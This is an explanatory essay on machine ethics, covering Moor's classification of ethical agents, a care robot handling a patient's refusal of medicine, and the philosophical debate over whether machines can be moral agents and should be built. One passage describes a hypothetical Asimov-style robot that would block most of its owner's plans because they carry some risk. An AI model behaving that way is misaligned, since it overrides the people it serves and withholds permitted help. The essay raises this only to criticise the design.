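# Machine ethics: the case for artificial moral agents and the problem of saying how well they must behave

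## What machine ethics is and where it came from

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make and act on moral decisions, and whether they should. A machine that makes and acts on such decisions is called an artificial moral agent, or AMA. The term describes what the machine does and leaves open whether it is conscious or whether anyone could fairly blame it. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen treats the word "artificial" as a warning, as in "artificial sweetener", which isn't sugar. He hopes that the slight strangeness of the phrase will keep people from overestimating the machines.

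Machine ethics has other names, including machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes the field from a builder's point of view, as an attempt to put moral decision-making into computers and robots. That description leaves out the people who study the project and think it is a mistake, who have written a good part of the literature.

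Machine ethics is about what machines themselves do, whereas computer ethics, an older field, is about what people do with computers, such as copying software they haven't paid for or looking up medical records they have no right to see. Allen and colleagues describe how Allen drove from Texas to California without trying a certain credit card until near the Pacific coast, where a petrol pump refused it. The card company's computer had detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no purchases along the way, and had automatically flagged the account. The machine had made a decision about a person, though nobody had misused the computer. A refused tank of petrol matters little, but in the same article Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system turned down a relative's life-saving operation.

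Robot ethics is harder to separate from machine ethics, because people use "robot ethics" to mean several things. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, lists three: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Machine ethics covers only the first, but it includes software that has no body as well as robots. Robot ethics, in its more usual sense, deals with the people. Asaro prefers not to divide the subject this way. He argues that a robot always works within a larger arrangement of people and equipment, and that responsibility for what happens is spread across all of it.

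### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Two people can disagree about whether a machine could be "ethical" simply because they have different machines in mind. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor published a classification that most of the field has used since, and in 2009 he restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions benefit or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time.

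An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine is an example. It has to pay out the right amount, it checks that the customer has the money, and it often limits daily withdrawals. Its designers thought about honesty and prudence, but nothing inside the machine represents either. Implicit agents can also be unethical, and Moor mentions a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam.

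An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. It identifies what matters morally in a situation and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had no everyday example to offer in 2009, so he imagined a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to decide whom to help first. Moor writes that such a robot would act *from* ethics, not merely according to it. The distinction goes back to Immanuel Kant, who saw a moral difference between a shopkeeper who gives honest change out of duty and one who does it because cheating is bad for business.

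A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements as well, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about something. A normal adult human is the everyday example.

Moor advised aiming for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agents might never exist and settling for implicit ones is "to be content with too little".

The scheme's lowest category is too broad, since almost any object with effects on people counts as an "agent", and the gaps between its four levels are very unequal. The roboticist Alan Winfield thinks the step from impact agents to implicit ones is small, the step to explicit agents is much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents is "a huge gulf", because a full ethical agent would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence. That reason weakens as AI improves, but Moor's own criteria are unaffected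 because they don't include intelligence. A program could outscore every human on every test and still, for all anyone knew, lack consciousness and free will.

Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, preferred a sliding scale with two dimensions: how independently a machine operates and how sensitive it is to ethical considerations. They speak of operational morality when the designers have decided in advance what the machine should do, and of functional morality when the machine itself has some capacity to notice and weigh what matters. Allen says these were never meant as strict distinctions. That seems wise, because real machines will fall between Moor's categories too.

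### A patient refuses a medicine

Suppose a robot in a care home brings a patient medicine at the usual hour, and the patient, an adult of sound mind, refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, come back and ask again later, or tell the doctor.

The case comes from Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot to handle a version of it. They identify three duties: to see that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that might follow from missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy, or right to decide. A robot that reminds the patient too often or reports to the doctor too soon violates that autonomy, while one that gives up at the first "no" may leave the patient to get ill. How much this matters depends on the medicine, since missing a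 heart drug is more serious than missing a vitamin pill.

The same building contains examples of each of Moor's categories. The alarm clock that happens to wake the patient in time for the dose is an ethical impact agent. A dispenser that locks after releasing the day's pills is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that weighed the patient's refusal against the likely harm would be an explicit ethical agent. The night nurse is a full ethical agent.

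Philosophers more often use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Allen and colleagues open with it and ask whether driverless trains might some day face a similar choice. The patient's refusal is a better test case in one respect, because care workers meet it all the time. Hardly anyone thinks that the same answer is right every time.

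It also shows how the three main families of ethical theory differ. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone it affects. A consequentialist robot would weigh the harm of a missed dose against the distress of further nagging and choose the action with the best expected result overall. Deontology holds that people have duties and rights that can make an act wrong even when its results would be good. A deontological robot might accept the refusal, even though it expected the patient's health to suffer, because a competent adult has the right to refuse treatment. Virtue ethics focuses on character and on what a good person would do. Its followers would want the robot to behave like a kind, honest and patient nurse, and would doubt that any formula could define that behaviour in advance.

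Many people who build ethical machines don't choose between results and duties. The Andersons work with what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another duty outweighs it in a given case. For instance, people should keep their promises, but they should break a trivial promise if that would prevent great harm. This approach suits the care robot well, but a list of duties doesn't settle the hard part, which is deciding which duty takes priority when they conflict over a particular patient's pill.

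Disagreement between ethical theories may matter less in practice than one would think from philosophy seminars. Allen points out that philosophers are drawn to the cases that divide them, because those cases test the theories, but that a utilitarian (the best-known sort of consequentialist), a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. Allen and Wallach worried instead that most machines then making harmful decisions could not take the harm into account under any theory.

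### From Asimov's laws to a research field

Machine ethics appeared in fiction before it became a field of research. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, recounts that in 1940 the young Isaac Asimov, tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, began to write about robots as the products of sensible engineers. Asimov's robots have three laws imprinted in their brains. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with either of the other laws.

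A robot with Asimov's laws would treat the patient's refusal of a medicine as an order, but would obey it only until it expected harm. The ban on harm through inaction would then override the patient's wishes entirely. Moor describes the same fault on a larger scale. Such robots might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and a robot assistant might block most of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson blames the ranking of the laws. Asimov's first law always comes first, and she argues that no duty should do so in every situation. Asimov needed laws that would go wrong in interesting ways because his stories depended on it.

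Scientists were slow to take up the subject. Anderson and Anderson credit W. S. McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, with the first scientific discussion of ethical machines, in 1952. More than thirty years later, Michael LaChat complained in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986) that ethicists had been almost silent about AI. LaChat taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio and became interested in the subject while teaching a course on minds and machines with a mathematician. His article asks whether anyone should build an AI that amounts to a person, and whether an AI could be moral. He uses medical ethics to answer the first question. The codes written after the Nazi experiments put the safety of the subject above the benefit to society, and a newly made artificial person would be the subject of a risky experiment that wasn't for its own good. LaChat concludes that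 the project is wrong on the face of it, unless the makers can guarantee the conditions of a decent existence. For the second question, he considers free will, emotion and the difficulty of applying general rules to particular cases, and finds none of them an obstacle in principle.

A year later the science writer Mitchell Waldrop gave the field its name. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so we may need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". The phrase didn't catch on at once. The Andersons' own timeline credits it to J. Storrs Hall, whose essay *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000) opened with Asimov's first law, but Waldrop had used the phrase in print thirteen years earlier.

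Also in 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", which gave the field its central problem. They noticed that human-like behaviour includes immoral acts, while moral perfection may be beyond any computer. The paper came about fairly accidentally. An AI journal had invited Allen to write something, and a leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including the ethical behaviour of machines. Allen worked on animal minds, so he went to Varner, a colleague who was an ethicist.

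Two meetings of the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, turned scattered papers into a field. At a workshop in 2004, the Andersons and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics". Michael Anderson recalls in the interview with Anderson and colleagues that most people then regarded the idea as science fiction. The project set out to give evidence that machines need not be very advanced before their behaviour raises ethical concerns, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does.

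AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. The contents list has nineteen papers (AAAI, 2005), including ones on a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles, a deontological machine, the use of formal logic to make robots ethical, what statistics could contribute to ethics, and the legal status of a nonbiological machine, as well as one presented as a critical view. The next year, some of the participants published in an issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that also carried Moor's classification.

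Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) addressed, as Allen puts it, how to morally improve the kinds of machine people were already building, and deferred the question of what morality ultimately is. The Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) grew out of the 2005 symposium and included work from the field's various camps.

The machines that people now argue about are mostly large language models, a newer kind of program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train the model further, with example answers and with ratings of its own answers, until it responds usefully to questions and instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A chatbot asked about the patient and the medicine will produce a sensible paragraph on autonomy and harm, though no programmer wrote a rule about either.

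Moor had allowed for this, since he thought a machine might get its ethics either from a long program of explicit instructions or from training a neural network. He also thought the lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to the whole project, and language models have removed much of its force. But they fit badly into his categories. A language model's output can include the considerations that an explicit ethical agent is supposed to reason with, though those considerations may not have produced the answer. Michael Anderson spent years trying to give machines principles they could cite. In the discussion with Anderson and colleagues, he doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee the behaviour of systems that learn from unvetted data and whose workings nobody can inspect.

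### Three questions

The debate comes down to three questions, and an answer to one of them doesn't settle the others.

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that, on most accounts, others can hold responsible for what it does. Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but thought they could proceed anyway because the immediate task was to get machines to act *as if* they were moral agents. Someone who is certain that no machine will ever be a moral agent can still want the care robot to respond properly to a refusal.

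Whether anyone should build an artificial moral agent depends on more than its competence. Moor observes that a robot might be perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, yet the person would still have good reason to prefer choosing it. The same may hold for much weightier decisions, though perhaps not where the humans in charge are biased or incompetent, as Moor thought they had been after Hurricane Katrina.

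While criticizing Asimov's laws, LaChat came to the question of how well a robot must behave. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his comrades is a hero, but nobody would have blamed him for staying where he was. Asimov's laws would require a robot to sacrifice itself, and LaChat wondered whether people really want to wire that into their robots, "making them all little Christs". Moor asked for much less, and wrote that robots needn't be perfect to be ethically competent, any more than people need to be. Nurses sometimes misjudge refusals and keep their jobs. Neither LaChat nor Moor says how often the care robot could misjudge them and still be fit to look after patients.

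## What a machine would need to be a moral agent

Suppose the care robot reports a patient's refusal to the doctor when it ought to have waited and asked again. One relative complains that the robot behaved badly, a second that it broke a duty to the patient, a third that it ignored a good reason to wait, and a fourth that it deserves blame. A machine could behave badly without having any duties, and it might have duties without deserving blame. People who argue over whether machines can be moral agents often have different complaints in mind.

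### Four meanings of "moral agent"

In the loosest sense, a moral agent is anything that can behave acceptably. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, quotes an encyclopedia article in which the weakest sense of the term covers people who never steal, even if only the fear of punishment stops them. He also quotes a survey that defines an artificial moral agent as software or a robot that can behave morally, or at least avoid behaving immorally. A care robot that usually handled refusals well would qualify, regardless of how it worked internally.

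Having duties is a stronger condition. A gale does no wrong when it flattens a house, because a gale has no duties. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes beings whose acts can be wrong from beings that others can hold responsible. A four-year-old who bites a nurse may be an example of the difference, since the child has arguably done something wrong, but few people would blame a child as they would an adult.

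Acting for moral reasons is a further condition. Two care robots might both wait an hour before asking again, one because the patient has a right to decide and the other because its makers found that waiting reduces complaints. An observer on the ward would see no difference. Finally, to be open to blame, a robot would have to be something the family could sensibly resent or expect an apology from.

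Semler counts eight meanings philosophers have given "moral agent", including autonomy, answerability to others and moral competence. People who build machines usually use the term for acceptable behaviour. Most philosophers who say no machine can be a moral agent are talking about reasons and blame, so they aren't necessarily contradicting the builders.

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. The nurse is both a moral agent and a moral patient, while a resident with advanced dementia may be only a moral patient. Semler sees no obvious reason why every moral agent must also be a moral patient, as is usually held. If the capacity to suffer is what makes a being a moral patient, and a moral agent doesn't need that capacity, then a robot could owe the residents honesty without being owed anything. The philosopher Luciano Floridi finds the idea of a moral agent that isn't a moral patient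 far-fetched. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), he compares such an agent to Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is never affected by it.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to define a moral agent without referring to minds. Their main tool is the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Floridi's 2014 chapter, a later version of the argument, describes three people discussing an object they never name. A collector says it has an anti-theft device and has had one owner, a mechanic says the engine isn't the original, and an economist says spare parts are expensive. They are probably all describing the same car, and none of them is mistaken.

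At a given level of abstraction, something is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without a prompt from outside. It is adaptive if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn.

Floridi uses a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in the early 1960s to show that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. The machine plays noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box of coloured beads, which stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the right box and makes that move. If the machine loses, the operator removes the beads that produced its moves, and if it draws or wins, the operator adds more of them. After enough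 games it never loses. Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that responds and makes its own moves but doesn't learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it learn, and so sees an agent. Someone who can look into the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for counting beads, and so doesn't see an agent.

Floridi defines a moral agent as one whose actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines two hospital carers that monitor patients, make decisions and revise their methods in the light of results. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One carer is a human and the other is a machine, but an observer at this level of abstraction can't tell which is which. He concludes that both are moral agents.

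The care robot passes easily if it learns from earlier refusals. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on whatever the observer measures, and they count such an agent as morally good if all its actions respect the threshold. For an email filter, Floridi suggests a maximum percentage of wrongly sorted messages. For the care robot, it might be a maximum percentage of misjudged refusals. He leaves people to choose the number by ethical judgement, so the account gives the form of the performance standard but not how strict it should be.

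They think the robot lacks responsibility. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. Floridi counts a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent, even though the dog thinks it is playing a game when it saves lives. People shouldn't scold a faulty care robot, but they can repair, disconnect or delete it, much as antivirus software deals with an infected file.

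Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that morality is inherently about evaluation, so it makes no sense to call something a moral agent and then decline to judge it responsible. She also thinks that autonomy in the sense of operating without human help is too minimal to matter, since tornadoes have it too. Semler objects that people who revise the concept of moral agency should explain why it needed revising.

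The matchboxes raise a further difficulty. If agency disappears when someone reads the code, the care robot is a moral agent for the nurses but not for the engineer who maintains it. The nurses might one day lose their agency in the same way, if science could describe a brain in enough detail. Floridi insists that some levels are better than others for a given purpose, which is fair, but he then needs a reason for preferring the level at which the robot looks like a nurse. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply from 2008, instead uses the same levels to bring out differences between humans and computers.

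### The case for consciousness

The more traditional approach is to keep a demanding definition of a moral agent and ask whether machines meet it. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that they don't, because they lack mental states. According to Semler, she allowed in later work with Merel Noorman that artefacts are moral agents only in the sense that they cause things, or in the metaphorical sense that they act on someone's behalf. The care robot would then act for the hospital, and the intentions behind its actions would be the hospital's.

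Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from accountability. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, which means at least that it, and nothing else, directly causes them. It must also know right from wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities: understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the ban on causing harm, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he argues that they presuppose it, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states like pride and shame.

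That last step is weaker than it looks. It gives the hospital a good reason not to punish the robot, but the robot may still have done wrong even if punishing it wouldn't work, just as a criminal who dies before trial is still guilty.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued instead that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, that a robot can only follow what programmers write down, and that robots therefore can't reproduce moral judgement. They also suggested that moral judgement may require some felt quality. Semler, in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), replies that the problem with rules comes from how people program machines. The objection wouldn't apply to a machine that could deliberate without a rulebook, whether or not it felt anything.

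Véliz gives the fullest argument that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, which requires understanding why they matter, and that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like. A being that feels nothing also can't value anything, so it has no moral motive. Algorithms feel nothing, so she concludes that they aren't moral agents. An agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

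Véliz's title comes from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie can give to charity, or betray its friends and apologise, without feeling pleasure or guilt. If someone asks it to get off their foot because it is hurting them, it steps back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given, because it has never felt pain. Her real-world example is an algorithm that finds customers for expensive, nearly worthless colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithm can't question whether this is right or choose to do more ethical work.

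The care robot has never been ill or had anyone nag it. For Véliz, the patient's autonomy could be at most an item on the robot's list, with a numerical weight. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one category, because nothing without feelings could identify ethical problems and respond to them properly.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another. That part of her argument is now outdated, because people argue chatbots out of their answers every day. She could reply that a chatbot doesn't feel the pull of the argument, but then she could no longer cite a failure to respond to reasons as evidence, and her case would depend entirely on the chatbot's lack of feeling.

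Véliz also makes the practical argument that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and sell them will escape blame for the harm. She may well be right, and that is a good reason for courts and companies to be careful, but it has no bearing on whether algorithms are moral agents. Responsibility can also be shared, as when a hospital hires a reckless nurse and both are to blame.

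### A robot that feels nothing

Semler defended the opposite conclusion in a thesis that Véliz supervised. In her article on consciousness, Semler asks the reader to imagine joining a team building a robot to be a moral agent. The team can give it any capacity that future technology allows, except phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt side of experience. The robot can have access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to the rest for reasoning and memory. Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible, which is a stricter standard than good behaviour. She argues that the robot could have all four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

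The robot has to be able to act, not just move. On the standard theory, an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone who wants a marker pen to write on a whiteboard may want it without any accompanying feeling. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is distinct from the desire. The care robot could believe that the patient has refused, want her to stay well, and intend to come back at four o'clock without feeling anything.

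It also needs moral concepts, which take more than using a few stock phrases correctly. A thinker who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should be able to think the reverse, and a moral agent should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Pain is the hard case because the robot would never know what pain feels like. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, and Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares such a machine to a blind person with a device that identifies colours. She could make most of the inferences that sighted people make, but she would miss the link between a colour and a mood, because that link depends on what the colour looks like. Semler answers that the blind person can learn that blue makes people calm,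 and even why, and that it is too demanding to say she lacks the concept of red just because she can't make some inferences.

The next requirement is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three abilities. The robot must notice what matters morally, treat it as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision as a result. Suppose the patient refuses because the tablets make her dizzy. The robot registers the dizziness, counts it as a reason to call the doctor, and calls. If she had only been tired, it would have waited. Véliz would say that the robot must also feel moved by these reasons. Semler grants that people usually do, but people can also reason their way to a decision when they feel little or when their feelings favor the wrong action, and nobody concludes that they were unresponsive to reasons.

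Moral understanding takes more than responding to reasons, because a robot could do that by following a rulebook it didn't understand. Semler borrows a test for understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, her other supervisor. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can reason about it in several ways: she can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, find the right reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. A robot that understood why it ought to respect a patient's refusal of tablets should be able to work out what to do when a patient refuses a bath.

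Elisa Aaltola has argued that understanding also requires affective empathy, the sharing of another person's feelings. Her evidence is the moral failings of psychopaths, who are good at working out what others feel but poor at sharing those feelings. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that their moral failings may come from a wider failure to govern themselves. Semler also points out that people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they cannot imagine what an octopus feels.

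Semler acknowledges that the octopus example has a weakness, because the people in it are conscious and have all felt some kind of pain. Véliz claims that this limited experience is what lets them understand experiences they have not had, and no example involving human beings can refute that. Semler calls her own claim to some extent speculative, because nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness. The same doubt applies to the belief about Switzerland held by the woman with the passport, because she is also conscious. Semler replies that the leading theories define belief by what it represents, by patterns of behaviour or by its causes and effects, without reference to feeling. Someone who rejects those theories has little reason to think the robot has any beliefs.

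#### Motivation and "true" agency

One objection is that a robot with all four capacities still wouldn't care. People help partly because it feels good and because guilt feels bad. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people do the right thing simply because it is right, moral motivation doesn't depend on a pleasant feeling. The robot could want the patient to be well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a nurse, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

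This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people are motivated by the promise of pleasure. It is less good against Véliz, who follows David Hume in holding that beliefs can't move anyone to act without sentiments. A nurse who sits up with a dying patient may expect no pleasure from it and still be acting out of feeling. Semler needs the robot's desires to motivate it as compassion motivates the nurse, and Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a desire that nobody feels can do that.

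The other objection is that Semler has described something that only resembles a moral agent and has weakened the concept to fit it. She replies that if only conscious acts count, much of what people do without thinking won't count either. She accepts that philosophers who treat emotion as part of responsibility itself will disagree with her. In her view, other critics must either name a further capacity that moral agency requires and that needs consciousness, or explain why the robot's version of one of the four capacities isn't good enough.

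Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason not to hold it responsible. Véliz considers much the same creature and calls it incoherent as a moral agent. They agree on what the zombie does, and no experiment could settle their disagreement, because a zombie by definition behaves just as a person would.

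Semler doesn't think today's machines are moral agents. In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, she argues that language models and similar systems have only minimal moral competence, and that they have no mental states on either of two major theories of what mental states are. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the finding about competence more than the one about mental states.

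### Whether a language model can commit itself

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar verdict on language models by a different route, and sets the argument out in steps:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
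3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't take their actions as their own.

It follows that language models aren't morally responsible, even though people can judge what they produce as right or wrong.

The second step depends on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, or "aboutness". Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet holds that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality.

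The title refers to how these models produce text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, and the program usually picks one partly at random. A care robot that ran on such a model might advise waiting on one run and calling the doctor on the next, even though nothing about the patient had changed. Keshet says that this isn't choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. He is surely right, but an operator can remove the randomness by setting the program to always pick the most probable word, and whether the robot makes choices would still be an open question.

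The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, and the support for it is mixed. Keshet cites John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules isn't understanding, and Stevan Harnad's that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Philosophers have disputed both arguments for decades. He also says that models learn only to predict human text and never train on their own output, but this leaves out the later training on ratings of the models' own answers. And he allows that a physical process could have intrinsic intentionality. A description of the mechanism therefore can't rule it out, since a cell-by-cell description of the nurse's brain wouldn't mention commitments either.

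Keshet is more persuasive about promises. In one conversation a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. Suppose the care robot promises at noon not to wake the patient and wakes her at two. A nurse who did that would know that she had broken her word. An engineer could give the robot a record of its promises, so that it usually kept them and apologised when it didn't. Keshet would call this a simulation of commitment. He rejects the functionalist view, on which a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, because behaving as if committed doesn't show that the commitment means anything to the robot. But he doesn't say what behaviour or internal feature would show that it did.

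### Changing the question

One way out of the deadlock is to judge machines by what they do and set aside questions about their inner lives. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, feared that this would narrow the idea of morality, as he thought had already happened with thinking. Once people came to regard thinking as computation, they could call a phone smart, and the idea of thinking no longer included thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. Under the moral Turing test, a machine counts as moral if judges can't tell its moral conduct from a human's. Beavers worried that if engineers adopt this standard, conscience and intention will become optional parts of morality, for people as well as for machines.

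The risk with the care robot is that the hospital may come to think of respect for patients as a low rate of complaints. This isn't inevitable, because the hospital can set a standard for the robot's behaviour without claiming that the behaviour is all there is to being moral. People can keep the two ideas separate, just as most people can call a phone smart without expecting it to be wise.

In 2020 the philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe concluded that participants in the debate were using many different concepts of moral agency, often poorly explained, and disagreed less than they supposed. They proposed asking instead how far people should include machines in the practices in which they normally treat each other as moral agents. On the ward, that means asking whether the robot should be allowed to decide about refusals at all, whether it should have to explain its decisions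 to the family, and who should apologise when it makes a wrong one.

Semler resists any approach that puts relationships ahead of capacities. People warm to things that are cute or look human, and companies have an incentive to give their products both qualities. In the past, people have also excluded oppressed groups from the moral community because they thought them incapable of the right kinds of relationships with its members. Semler notes that people have lately begun to keep pigs as pets and to think better of them. In her view, the friendship only revealed abilities that pigs already had, and those abilities were what mattered.

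Véliz also finds it unsatisfying to stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents, but she says people ask because of the practical consequences, above all because someone has to answer for what the machines do. Behdadi and Munthe start from the same concern. Their proposal is the better guide for a hospital manager, who can't wait for a settled theory of consciousness. Under it, the manager still can't ignore the robot's capacities altogether, because asking the robot to explain itself is of little use unless its explanation has something to do with why it acted.

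Conceptual arguments can at least rule out some bad inferences. Good behavior doesn't show that a robot is acting for moral reasons, and a robot that nobody can punish may still have duties. These arguments can also help researchers decide what to look for, as Hills's test of understanding does. They can't establish whether a particular robot would pass that test, and they haven't settled whether a robot that passed it but felt nothing would be a moral agent. Arvan suggests using "artificial moral agent" as a label for the machines that interest researchers in the field, and leaving open which of them are moral agents.

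Even with a settled definition of a moral agent, the hospital would still have to decide how many refusals the robot may misjudge. A machine that meets none of the definitions might make fewer mistakes than the nurse, who meets all of them but could still be bad at her job.

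## Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

A hospital could be sure that its robot makes fewer mistakes than the nurse and still have doubts about handing over the decision. The best-known case against doing so is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They rejected all the reasons they reviewed that machine ethicists had given for building AMAs. They count a robot as an AMA only if its moral reasoning covers more than safety and security. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, though academics could go on studying them, and said that machine ethicists now had the burden of proof.

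In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers and commentators replied separately to the critique. They disagree with each other nearly as often as with the critics, but all eight agree that the research is worth doing. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended a more limited claim, that some machines should make moral decisions in some settings.

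### Whether the machines are coming anyway

Allen and Wallach called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". The reasoning is that companies will put robots into hospitals, homes and armies, where they will face situations in which someone could get hurt and will need some way of deciding what is right. Matthias Scheutz, who works on robots and moral competence, thinks almost any everyday situation can turn into such a situation.

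Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that if the possibility of harm were enough reason to give a machine ethics, fridges and kettles would need ethics too. They also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a nursing home is surrounded by illness and death, yet nobody expects it to reason about them. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls, detects patterns of breathing and speech that go with heart attacks, and alerts the operator, who decides what to do.

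Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents, thinks Corti is the wrong example, because a person still does the job. If the emergency service automated everything from answering the call to sending the ambulance, it would automate the moral part of the job too. It could decide against full automation, ignore the moral part, or try to build a system that handled it acceptably. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about driverless cars, where an emergency leaves no time to consult anyone.

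Winfield, another of the eight, sides with the critics here. He wrote in 2019 that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes, and that a moratorium was premature because nobody had begun to develop commercial ones. People now take moral questions to commercial chatbots, so his argument against a moratorium is out of date. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, add that somebody has to decide to allow driverless cars on the roads, and that a government could insist on a human in charge. The existence of a technology doesn't create a duty to use it, as the example of nuclear weapons shows.

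Fossa's point holds despite all this because it is conditional. If people fully automate a task that takes moral judgement, they automate the judgement too. That they will do so is a prediction about companies and governments, and even a safe prediction isn't a reason to build artificial moral agents, as Formosa and Ryan admit.

A related argument is that a complicated robot will meet situations its makers didn't foresee, so they can't tell it in advance what to do, and it will need moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the robot works. Nobody knows what move the Go-playing program AlphaGo will make next, but this doesn't matter, because it can only play Go. Robbins later called this kind of restriction envelopment. A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so it never hits anyone with a plate, as a humanoid dishwashing robot might. The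 equivalent for driverless cars would be zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and with signs the cars could read in any weather.

Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would leave everyone outside them exposed to human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous. A dog could still get into a zone, and a car could still break down in front of another. The care robot is even harder to isolate, since the patient would have to be with it.

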